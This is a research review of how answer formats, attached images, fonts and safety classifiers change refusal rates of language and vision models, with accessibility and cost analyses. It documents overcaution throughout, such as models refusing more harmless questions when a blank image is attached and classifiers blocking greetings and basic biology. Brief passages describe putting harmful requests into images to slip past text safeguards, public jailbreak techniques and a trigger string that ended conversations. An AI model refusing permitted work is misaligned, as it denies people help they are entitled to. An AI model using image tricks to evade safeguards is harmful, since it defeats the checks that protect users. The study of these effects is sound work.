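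In the multiple-choice format, the instruction to reply with only a letter suppresses refusals, and the list of options doesn't. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple-choice left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with nothing but the letter cut it to about 0.05. The effect was the same with three different wordings and with the instruction in either the system message or the user's message.

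According to the paper, a fast process for choosing a letter crowds out a slower process that leads to refusal. The order of the layers doesn't quite fit this explanation. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a choice that Llama makes at layers 15 to 18 can't have weakened the refusal signal at layer 11. The ten letter heads are higher still, at about layers 24 to 31. Something earlier, most likely the processing of the instruction, must have weakened the signal before these heads contributed.

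The mechanism can't be universal either, because the Llama 2 models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested must have refused more often when they had to answer with only a label.

Placement may also matter for other instructions. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three open vision-language models questions that the attached images couldn't answer, with an instruction to decline if the evidence was insufficient. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered the rate of declining by about 8 percentage points on two InternVL3 models and raised it by 15 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Declining for lack of evidence isn't a refusal in the sense used here, but since only the order of the text changed, the test would be worth repeating with borderline-benign prompts.

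### Harmful words in a picture

Li and colleagues tested whether models respond to harm in pictures as they do to harm in typed text. They combined 472 harmful requests with three kinds of typed message and eight image conditions. The typed message was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless instruction, or a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a white square, random noise, an everyday photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request shown as text in three styles (monospaced type, handwriting and a poster).

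The table shows, to the nearest percent, how often each model refused the harmless instruction in six of the eight conditions:

| Model | No image | White square | Harmful picture | Harmful words, monospaced | Harmful words, handwriting | Harmful words, poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 5% | 19% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 15% | 42% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 5% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 42% |
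| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 1% | 25% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2% | 3% | 18% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 3% | 3% | 18% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3% | 3% | 6% | 19% | 21% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 5% | 17% | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 1% | 1% | 4% | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Eight of the ten models refused more often when shown an image of harmful words in monospaced type than when shown a harmful picture. Li and colleagues explain that the model reads the words in the image, which then activate the same internal mechanisms as harmful typed text. The two Qwen3.5 models don't fit this explanation, because they refused more often when shown the picture.

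The neutral question gave a similar result. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% with a harmful picture and from 62% to 100% with harmful words. GLM-4.1V refused 10% of the time with the picture and 62% with the words. Refusing is the right response, since the question asks how to carry out the harmful activity. But part of the gap may arise because a sentence can state a harmful aim outright, while a picture of the same subject may leave the aim unclear.

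When the typed message was harmful, the image usually made less difference. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 86% of harmful requests without an image and 96% with a white square, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 91% without an image and 77% with a harmful picture. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This selection limits how much an image can raise refusals, and it can exaggerate the drops.

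Researchers searched each model for single neurons (individual numbers inside a layer) that help produce refusals of harmful typed text. They found 48 to 130 per model, about one in ten thousand. Disabling these neurons lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of a neutral question paired with a harmful picture by 20 points. Refusals of harmful pictures therefore seem to depend partly on neurons that handle typed text. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new images.

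These results support the account of Li and colleagues but leave gaps in it. On some models, the disabled neurons mostly controlled the stock phrases of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. The researchers also don't report separate neuron test results for harmless instructions with harmful words in the image, the case most important to their explanation of over-refusal. Their account also can't explain why a white square raises refusals, since the square contains no words.

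The last three columns of the table are the closest thing in print to a comparison of monospaced type with other styles. Monospaced words produced more refusals than poster lettering on all ten models (29% against 22% on average) and more than handwriting on seven. But the request itself was typed, and the image contained a separate, harmful text. The researchers also didn't match the layouts, so the poster and handwriting may have been harder to read, and a model that misses some of the harmful words may be less likely to refuse. When the typed message was harmful too, refusal rates for the three styles differed by at most four points on every model.

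### How an image shifts the sense of safety

Zou and colleagues studied two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using only a model's activations. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when the requests were all text, with captions in place of the images, and about 65% of the time with the actual images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

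When given requests with images, a classifier trained on typed requests labelled about 95% of the safe ones as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image shifts a model's activations towards those that safe typed requests normally produce, so the model treats harmful requests as safer than they are.

Two further results make it less likely that the classifier failed just because its input was unfamiliar. Groups of harmful requests whose activations moved further towards the safe side were more likely to get a harmful answer. When the researchers removed the part of the shift that lay along the direction from unsafe to safe, models refused harmful requests more reliably without losing much ability.

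This matches how LLaVA-1.5-7B behaved in the blank-image experiments, where a white image made it refuse less and give more harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-8B did the opposite. Perhaps an image shifts their activations towards refusal, but Zou and colleagues didn't test those models.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from typed prompts also work on prompts with images. Pushing activations along them made models refuse more unsafe requests, but stronger pushes also made some models, including ones from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 families, refuse more safe ones. A white image has a similar effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. A researcher could test directly whether the image works through the refusal direction by running the same borderline prompts with and without it and measuring how far the activations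 move along that direction. If they moved towards refusal on Qwen3-VL-8B, did not move on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and moved away from refusal on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal direction would account for all three results. If they did not move on Qwen3-VL-8B, the image would have to act in some other way.

### Whether models perceive fonts

The font of text in an image can affect refusals only if the model retains some information about the font internally. Two benchmarks, both called FontBench, test whether models can identify fonts in images.

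In *FontBench*, Benson (2026) showed models a short text on a white background and asked for six attributes: the font family, its category (serif, non-serif, monospace, handwriting or other), weight, modifiers such as italic, letter spacing and line height. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got all six right on 40.1% of 728 images. Most of its mistakes were about the font family, and its score rises to 83.2% when that attribute is excluded.

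The page for Benson's *FontBench* gives results by attribute, which are more useful here. Astra named the font family correctly on 45.1% of the images, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 65.1%. They scored 96.8% and 97.3% on the font category, the attribute that matters for monospace. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the 17 models, scored 62.1%.

The page doesn't give a separate score for monospaced fonts, but the overall error rate limits how low that score could be. Six of the 50 families are monospaced, so if the images are spread evenly, about 12% of them show monospaced type. Astra got the category wrong on 3.2% of all images. Even if every mistake involved a monospaced font, it would still have recognised about three quarters of the monospaced images. The newest models can evidently tell monospaced type from other type in a clean picture.

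In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 somewhat older models with four-option multiple-choice questions about text in 26 fonts. Gemini 3 Flash identified the font family correctly 81% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% and Qwen3-VL-8B 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most models were almost perfect on colour, but none scored above 34% at identifying whether text was regular, bold, italic or bold italic. They often confused similar fonts, such as Arial and Helvetica, but rarely mistook a serif font for a monospaced one.

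Zhou and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 artificial examples, which raised its score on font families from 37% to 53%. They infer that the model's image encoder already captured the fonts and that the training only taught the model to report them. This is plausible because so few examples produced the improvement, but the training could also have taught the model to detect new features. Reading font categories directly from the model's activations before fine-tuning would be a better test.

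A model that can't name a font may still be affected by it. To name Courier, the model must connect the shape of the letters to the word "Courier", which its training may never have required. The font can affect the model as long as it produces different activations from those for Times. The words in the picture can also interfere with naming the font. When the picture spelled out the name of a different font, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 34% to 16% on a harder test with 15 choices.

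Wang, Larson and Zhao (2026), in *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions*, found that the style of text in an image can affect a model's response even when the model reads the word correctly. They made pictures of the names of 32 cat and dog breeds in eight plain fonts and eight decorative ones, such as Brush Script, and kept only the pictures that both models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-4o mini, had read correctly. Then they asked the models for typical attributes of each breed.

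On both models, the style of the lettering changed how often particular words appeared for every breed. On Qwen, the three most common attributes differed between styles for 13 of the 32 breeds. For the Maine Coon, a large cat, "gentle" replaced "strong" in the top three when the lettering was decorative instead of plain.

The reported p-values (below 0.001 for every breed) are probably too low, because the researchers sent each prompt five times at temperature 0 and counted the near-identical replies separately. A more convincing result is that descriptions varied less between two fonts of the same style than between a plain font and a decorative one.

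Colour may explain some of the difference, since the plain lettering was always black and the decorative lettering came in five colours. The study also doesn't separate monospaced from proportional type, because the eight plain fonts included Consolas, which is monospaced. Models have no reason to refuse to describe a cat, so the study shows only that lettering can influence what a model writes.

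A model's ability to recognise a font doesn't show that the font affects what it refuses. A model could identify monospaced type every time and still refuse the same requests in Courier and in Times.

### The possible causes compared

Five explanations could account for some of the effects of formatting:

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it | Tested on refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
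| Poor legibility | Refusals change mainly on pictures that the model misreads | A font changes refusals of prompts that the model can copy out correctly | No |
| An association learned in training, such as monospaced type with code or logs | Several monospaced fonts change refusals in the same way, mostly on requests that could concern computers | A large test finds no difference between closely matched monospaced and proportional fonts | No. For monospace it is a guess |
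| Safety training mostly on typed text | Images weaken refusals of harmful requests, and safety training with images closes the gap | The gap remains after thorough safety training with images | Partly, on older open models |
| A separate safety classifier | The change disappears when the model runs without the classifier | The same change appears on a model that has no classifier | Yes on open models, no on commercial ones |
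| An answer format that competes with refusal | Requiring a bare letter lowers refusals, and disabling the heads that pick the letter restores them | Refusals stay level or rise when the model must give a letter | Yes, with a causal test that worked on one small model |

More than one of these explanations can be true, because different kinds of formatting may work in different ways. The answer-format explanation has the best causal evidence, but it does not account for the effects of fonts or attached images.

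The rise in refusals with a white image is the hardest result to explain. Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often even though there was no classifier, the image had no words to misread, and the answer format didn't change. Safety training on typed text alone would more likely make a model too permissive with images, as LLaVA-1.5-7B was.

That leaves some kind of learned association as the best candidate. A developer who adds images to safety training might use mostly harmful examples, since those are the ones the model must learn to refuse. The model could then learn to treat the image itself as a reason to refuse. No one has tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B or the commercial models. Qwen3-VL-8B's developers could test it by checking how many of the safety examples with images were harmless, then retraining a small model with more harmless ones. If the shift didn't shrink, this explanation would probably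 be wrong.

If poor legibility changes what models refuse, monospaced type should have almost no effect, because ordinary monospaced fonts are easy to read at a reasonable size. If the font's association with code matters, it could lower refusals of questions like the one about killing a process, or it could suggest hacking and raise them. Either result would fit this second explanation, so a researcher who wants to test it should say in advance which way refusals will move, and on which prompts.

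## What users and developers report about deployed products

A user's complaint is good evidence that a product refused a request, but weak evidence about why. The user can't see the system message, can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier that screens it, and seldom sends the same request again in another format. When Anthropic's safeguards block a message, the company tells the user that editing it before retrying often helps. If the edited message gets an answer, the user can't tell whether the new wording or the second attempt made the difference. Complaints also don't show how often a product refuses, because people rarely post about the requests that went through.

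User and developer reports are still worth reading because they describe complete products, including the web pages, tools and filters that most of the experiments left out.

### A test string inside a code tag

The clearest report of markup making a difference involves a string of characters from Anthropic's documentation that can make Claude end a conversation as if someone had broken the rules. In early 2026 the programmer Kyle Kingsbury wrote on his blog, Aphyr, that he had put the string on web pages and asked Claude to read them. Claude seemed to ignore the string in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs, and ended the conversation only when he put it inside an HTML code tag, which browsers normally display in a monospaced font.

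The string was a deliberate test feature. Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that developers need to check how their software handles a refusal that cuts off a response, and the string let them trigger one without writing a harmful request. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the system so that the string no longer worked.

Kingsbury didn't explain why the tag mattered. The software that fetched the page may have altered the string. Such software often converts HTML into Markdown, a simpler markup in which underscores can mean italics. A converter may put a backslash before an ordinary underscore to prevent this, turning `test_string` into `test\_string`, but it leaves text inside a code tag unchanged. Anthropic's string contained several underscores, so if this happened, a filter looking for an exact match would have missed the string in a paragraph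 but caught it in a code tag.

This is a guess, but it fits Frichette's warning that the string would work anywhere in Claude's input, including logs and support tickets. He also doesn't mention needing a code tag. Typing the string directly into a chat, with and without backticks, would have been a good test of it while the string still worked.

Kingsbury's tests were informal, and he noted that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of downloading the current one, so an edit to a page could seem to have no effect. He avoided this problem by using new addresses. One of his readers commented that the string had done nothing on his own sites. That reader hadn't tried the tag, which might explain the result, but an old stored copy could explain it too.

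If the conversion explanation is right, the markup only affected whether a built-in trigger reached the filter intact. The case is not evidence that code formatting makes Claude refuse ordinary questions.

### Sessions that contained only "hello"

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. People complained almost at once that the classifiers flagged harmless requests. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in the technology news site The Register, describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling.

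Famulare, who was using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that the classifier flagged the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" and Claude hadn't yet opened a file or used a tool. The classifier kept Fable from answering the greeting, but Opus 4.8 took over, so he could still have received a reply.

Famulare typed "hello", but Claude Code sends every message with a system message, descriptions of the available tools, and the names of any outside data sources the user has connected. The model may therefore receive a long document that ends with the one word the user typed.

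According to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-review software, Famulare saw the problem in six sessions in a row and concluded that the classifier was reacting to this hidden material. The name of one of his data sources mentioned the global burden of disease, which might have triggered a classifier looking for dangerous biology.

An anonymous test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, makes his explanation more plausible. It sent Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions through Claude Code, each in a separate session:

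| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup. If the standard material that Claude Code sends had set off the classifier, Fable 5 would have blocked the mathematics and philosophy questions too. Something particular to Famulare's account, such as the names of his data sources, is therefore a more likely trigger. The two reports may involve different versions of the classifier, though, since Anthropic can adjust it at any time.

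Famulare could have tested his explanation by typing "hello!" again with the data sources disconnected, and then with them reconnected under neutral names, but Hyrax mentions no such test. If the flags had disappeared both times, the names would almost certainly have been the cause.

Every exam prompt told Claude to reply with only a letter, an instruction that almost eliminated refusals in two small open models. It didn't prevent refusals of the biology questions, probably because a separate classifier was screening them and could stop a request however easy it was for the model to answer. The test had no open-ended versions of the questions for comparison, so the letter format may still have helped a little.

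The test had 15 questions per subject, so some of the finer comparisons are weak. Its headline finding is that Fable 5 blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, but the gap was four questions, with a p-value of about 0.10. Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, which is consistent with a true block rate of up to about 6%.

### Guessing at the trigger

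Users who don't know what a classifier received tend to guess what triggered it. The software engineer Addy Osmani listed harmless requests that Fable 5 had passed to Opus, including "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, and code with a variable named DNA. He also thought that anything containing the letters "bio" would trigger the classifier, and gave "dependency" as an example, although that word doesn't contain "bio".

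A classifier refusal can come with a policy label, which helps developers a little. If the refusal of Famulare's greeting had been labelled "bio", that would have supported his explanation. But the label doesn't show which words caused the refusal, and Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* says that some refusals have no label.

One policy area on that page concerns the format of an answer. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in its replies, and a classifier can refuse requests for it. Common causes include a section for the model to write its thoughts in before answering, or a field called "reasoning" in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The wording may be in a system message or tool description that the person asking the question never sees.

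A developer building a recipe app might ask for each recipe as JSON with the fields "ingredients", "steps" and "reasoning". The "reasoning" field could then lead the model to refuse a user's request for a pasta recipe, with nothing in the visible question to explain the refusal. This is a documented way for an answer template to cause refusals of harmless questions, though it isn't purely an effect of presentation, because the extra field changes the task by asking for additional content.

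Anthropic lists this policy area among those where it measures few false positives. That may be true by its own standard, because the rule forbids requests for the model's reasoning. The person who wanted a pasta recipe would still reasonably call the refusal a mistake.

### How many sessions, and what Anthropic changed

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers as well as mistakes, so if it is accurate, false alarms occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

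This average is compatible with Famulare's experience. If 100 people use the model equally often, and four of them have a setup that triggers the classifier in every session while the other 96 never trigger it, the average is 4% of sessions, but those four can hardly use Fable 5 at all. The share of refusals also depends on the subject. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

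Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards that made Fable 5 less useful for building rival AI models without telling the user, and promised to make them visible, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). In a post, Hyrax seems to confuse these safeguards with the silent switching to Opus that Famulare had described, and treats the announcement as a reversal of that switching. Anthropic had said at launch that users would learn of every switch to Opus, so either Famulare missed the notice or the software failed to show one. In a separate statement to The Register, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards were too strict and said it was working on false positives in biological research.

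The strictness was largely intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June as the model returned from a suspension under US export controls, describes a "safety margin", which means that the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past it. Anthropic had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The returning version also had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged routine coding more often.

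A large safety margin could make a product more sensitive to irrelevant details. If a request must look clearly safe to get through, a disease database in the tool list may be enough to get a greeting blocked. This resembles the threshold explanation for blank images, though nobody outside Anthropic can check how close "hello" was to the threshold.

Complaints continued after the model came back. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several from early July. In one, a user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer along with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message. A screenshot of such a notice therefore doesn't prove that the user got no answer.

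The largest change came on 7 August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It had since rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. In September, Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. These changes should have helped people who ask about cells and proteins. The August post doesn't mention greetings or tool names, so it's unclear whether the August changes fixed Famulare's problem.

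### A book page that Claude wouldn't transcribe

A user reported on a discussion forum that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had refused to transcribe a screenshot of a Kindle book. They had taken the screenshot because they couldn't copy the text. The passage described the beliefs of Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister in 1995. Claude had also refused with other parts of the same book, and the user cancelled their subscription.

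Another forum member, who thought the user wanted a Hebrew translation, pasted the passage as text and got a translation on the first try. This was nearly an accidental test of whether Claude would accept the passage as text after refusing it as an image. But the member had also asked for a different task, and had told Claude that the translation was for teaching history and that they didn't endorse Amir's views. Either change could explain why Claude complied.

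The first user's other complaints suggest that the subject mattered at least as much as the screenshot. Claude had also refused to help with a passage from the Quran and to give details about Tuol Sleng, a Khmer Rouge prison in Cambodia, and neither request needs a picture. The user said they eventually persuaded Claude each time, so explanations had some effect.

A proper control would have kept the instruction the same and changed only the format. Typed text doesn't need transcribing, so a better test would be to ask for a summary of the passage, once from the screenshot and once from typed text. The user could also have sent a screenshot of a dull page from the same book. If Claude had summarised the dull page and the typed passage but refused the screenshot of the passage, the picture format would have been part of the cause. If it had also refused the typed passage, the subject would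 have been enough to cause a refusal. Each version would need several runs.

### OpenAI's screenshot tests in 2023

A company can compare how a model handles typed requests and pictures of the same requests much more easily than a user can. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes an early example. OpenAI worried that people would get around its text safeguards by putting harmful requests into pictures, so it turned a set of typed requests used to test refusals into screenshots. The model and OpenAI's other safeguards together refused 100% of them, which was the company's target. On typed requests, the new model refused about as well as the text-only GPT-4.

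As part of its work to reinforce refusals, OpenAI gave the model extra training on harmful typed requests with the worst phrases replaced by pictures. A photograph of a knife, for example, might stand in for "kill". Afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI also added a filter for words in images. Text-recognition software extracted the words, and a moderation system scored them for harmful content. The font shouldn't affect such a filter if the software reads the words correctly. But the model still received the image, so the font could in principle have affected whether it refused.

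The results show that moving harmful words into a picture no longer got them past the safeguards. But OpenAI reported no refusal rates for harmless requests, either as text or as images, so it is unclear whether the model would have answered a screenshot of "How do I kill a Python process?"

Some models refuse more with a blank image, possibly because their safety training examples with pictures were mostly harmful. OpenAI's report describes adding harmful examples with pictures and doesn't mention balancing them with harmless ones. The company may have balanced them anyway, and the report covers a 2023 model, so it shows only that a developer might train a model this way.

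Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 reports that an outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, which reword or disguise a request to get past safeguards. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The post doesn't report results for harmless requests disguised in the same 30 ways, which would have shown how often the disguise alone causes a refusal.

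## Consequences for accessibility and reliability, and what reduces them

Someone who gets a refusal after attaching an image can often remove the image and ask again, but some people can't. A blind person asking about a medicine leaflet may have only a photograph of it, a historian may have only a scan of a document, and an office worker may have only a screenshot of a program that doesn't let users copy text. If a model refuses more often when a request comes with an image, these people can't easily avoid the extra refusals.

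### When an image is the only way in

The font Sans AI can leave a blind reader with only an image of a document. RMIT, a university in Melbourne, made it to stop AI companies from collecting writers' text in bulk. Its software replaces every character in a document with a random code, and only that document's copy of the font draws the right letter for each code. A sighted reader sees a normal page, but a program that reads the underlying characters gets nothing useful.

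In The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (December 2026), a blogger who uses a screen reader, which speaks the text on a screen, describes a test of a one-page sample. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, reported that the page was empty in two programs and read out nothing in a third. Its image-recognition feature gave a three-sentence description that changed with every attempt. Claude couldn't extract any text from the file either, but it then processed the page as an image and read all nine paragraphs word for word.

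The font barely slowed an AI model down, but the blind reader could learn nothing about the page without AI. The Inclusive Lens argues that such a page fails the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which RMIT has adopted, because it is effectively pictures of letters with no text alternative.

Another font, ShieldFont, replaces about a quarter of the words in a web page's source with plausible decoys and draws the real words on the screen. On the font's demonstration page, the blogger heard VoiceOver read random words that made no sense. A language model that reads the source would also get the decoys, so it could refuse a question because of a word that sighted readers don't see.

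The Sans AI test covered one page on a harmless subject and didn't measure refusals. But if the page had come from a crime screenplay and the reader had asked how the poison in the story works, Claude would have received the question with an image attached.

The claim that disabled people get more needless refusals is therefore an inference from the fact that some people have to send images and the finding that several models refuse more harmless questions when a blank image is attached. A model may treat a relevant image, such as a photo of the leaflet the question is about, differently from an unrelated blank one. The effect also depends on the model. A blind person might notice no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash but a large one with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

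For a direct test, researchers would collect photographs that blind people have taken of leaflets, letters and screens, along with the questions they wanted to ask. They would send each question once with the photograph and once with the photographed text typed out, and count misread photographs separately from refusals.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the people affected can't discover or avoid this problem unless someone tells them about it. In one of their examples, from Qwen3-VL-8B, the reply with the blank image opened with "I can't help with that", so the user couldn't tell from it that the image had made a difference. Someone who can retype the question might find out by accident, but someone who has only a photograph probably won't.

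### What a refusal does to the user

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react to refusals. They had 599 US adults each rate 18 answers from what looked like a live AI system. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a short explanation. Half of the other answers were correct and half deliberately wrong.

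People rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5, whether they saw two or four of them. Adding an explanation raised the rating to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.4 among those who saw four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. People in every group were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they could tell that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones.

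Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations help when refusals are rare but not when they are frequent. Repetition might also explain this result. The system gave only two explanations, that it couldn't find enough information or that it had found conflicting information. People who saw two refusals read each explanation once, while those who saw four read each one twice. More varied explanations might have helped even when refusals were frequent.

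The five groups gave the system about the same overall rating, so neither the number of refusals nor the explanations made a clear difference. People also didn't think the remaining answers were more accurate when the system sometimes refused. However, people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the refusing systems about 0.4 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the one that never refused.

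The similar overall ratings are only weak evidence that refusals do little damage to a product. The participants were paid to rate answers to questions the researchers had chosen, so a refusal didn't stop them from doing anything they cared about. The system also refused because it lacked information, not for safety reasons. The highest refusal rate was 22%, which the researchers based on how often an older vision-language model had refused harmless prompts. That is far below the 63% of borderline-benign prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused with a white image.

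Pasch studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to questions they asked themselves. Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons overall. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% and technical refusals won 13%.

Users were more forgiving of refusals when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. A stock refusal of a harmless question meets neither condition, so it is probably among the replies users like least. The votes compare single answers, so they don't show whether people stop using a product that refuses too often.

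### An average that hides the problem

A company that watches only its overall refusal rate could miss a large problem with images. Take a service that receives 10,000 harmless questions a day, of which 500 are borderline-benign and 9,500 are neutral. If it uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rates from the blank-image experiment apply, the daily refusals are:

| Questions | Number a day | Refused as text | Refused with an image |
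|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 190 (2%) |
| Borderline-benign | 500 | 60 (12%) | 315 (63%) |
| All | 10,000 | 250 (2.5%) | 505 (5.05%) |

Attaching an image to every question raises the overall refusal rate by only about two and a half points, but all 255 extra refusals go to people with borderline questions, whose chance of being refused rises from about one in eight to nearly two in three.

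The problem is even harder to see if only a tenth of the questions come with an image. The service then refuses about 276 questions a day instead of 250, so the overall rate rises from 2.5% to about 2.8%. Chance would often move the daily count by 15 or so, so a rise of 26 could easily be mistaken for random variation.

The consequences would be much larger for a service that handles many sensitive subjects, such as a sexual health advice line. If 40% of its questions were borderline, attaching an image to all of them would raise the overall refusal rate from 6% to about 26%.

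These figures probably overstate the effect on everyday questions, because the borderline prompts came from a part of OR-Bench designed to be hard for models. A model may be less likely to start refusing a milder question about medicines or crime. The example also assumes that real photographs have the same effect as a white rectangle.

### How bad a harmful answer must be

Extra refusals of harmless questions might be worth accepting if they also prevent enough harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the point at which the two balance:

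k = ((1 − π) / π) × (benign cost / harm prevented)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. The benign cost is the rise in refusals of harmless requests, and the harm prevented is the fall in harmful answers to harmful requests, both in percentage points. The result, k, is a threshold. The extra caution the image causes does more good than harm if one harmful answer is more than k times as bad as one needless refusal.

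For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a white image raised refusals of borderline prompts by 51 points and lowered harmful answers by 18. If 1% of requests are harmful,

k = (0.99 / 0.01) × (51 / 18) ≈ 281.

Counting cases gives the same result. If 9,900 of 10,000 requests are harmless and 100 are harmful, the image causes 0.51 × 9,900 = 5,049 extra refusals and prevents 0.18 × 100 = 18 harmful answers. That is about 281 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

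This calculation has a serious weakness, because it applies the 51-point rise to every harmless request. Claude's refusals of neutral questions didn't rise at all. If only 5% of the harmless requests are borderline, as in the traffic example, the image causes about 252 extra refusals instead of 5,049, and k falls to 14. The next table compares the two assumptions for the three commercial models that showed the effect, again with 1% of requests harmful:

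| Model | k if all harmless requests are borderline | k if 5% are borderline and 95% are neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 281 | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 673 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 380 | 223 |

Flash-Lite's figure falls much less because that model also refused more neutral questions. Zhang and colleagues say the trade-off looks worse in real traffic because most requests are harmless. This is true of Flash-Lite, but for Claude and GPT-4o mini the balance depends on the ratio of borderline to harmful questions, not the number of neutral ones.

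Whether k is acceptable also depends on the kind of harm. Most people would accept 14 needless refusals, or even 281, to prevent one set of working instructions for a biological weapon, but few would accept 14 to prevent one insulting joke. A single value of k for all subjects therefore isn't a good guide to policy, and a developer could reasonably want more caution about pathogens than about harassment.

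Outsiders don't know what share of requests is harmful. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, every value in the table would be about ten times as large. The harm prevented is also uncertain. Claude's 18 points come from 18 prompts out of 100, with an approximate 95% interval of 12 to 27 points, so the 281 could be anywhere from about 190 to 430. GPT-4o mini's figure is much less certain, because the image prevented only five harmful answers, which could be chance.

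The formula also counts every harmful answer as equally bad and every refusal as equally damaging. It leaves out partial answers and the fact that people can often find the same information elsewhere. It also leaves out who gets refused, although two hundred refusals do more damage when they fall on people who can't retype their question.

### Transcribing the picture first

Telling a model to ignore an irrelevant image removed only about a quarter of the extra refusals, so developers need a stronger fix. If a picture contains only words, a product can transcribe it with text-recognition software and send the model the text instead.

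*VISTA-Bench* tested this on accuracy. It contains 1,500 questions, each available as typed text and as a picture of the text. The researchers gave two models the questions in both forms, and then as transcriptions by three text-recognition programs. The models answered this share correctly:

| Form of the question | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Picture | 52.3% | 50.2% |
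| Transcribed by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Transcribed by DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Transcribed by Tesseract | 33.2% | 35.4% |

The best transcriptions recovered about half of the loss on Qwen3-VL-8B and about three quarters on InternVL3.5-8B. Tesseract, an older transcription program, made the results far worse than leaving the question as a picture, so a product that transcribes badly would harm the people it is meant to help.

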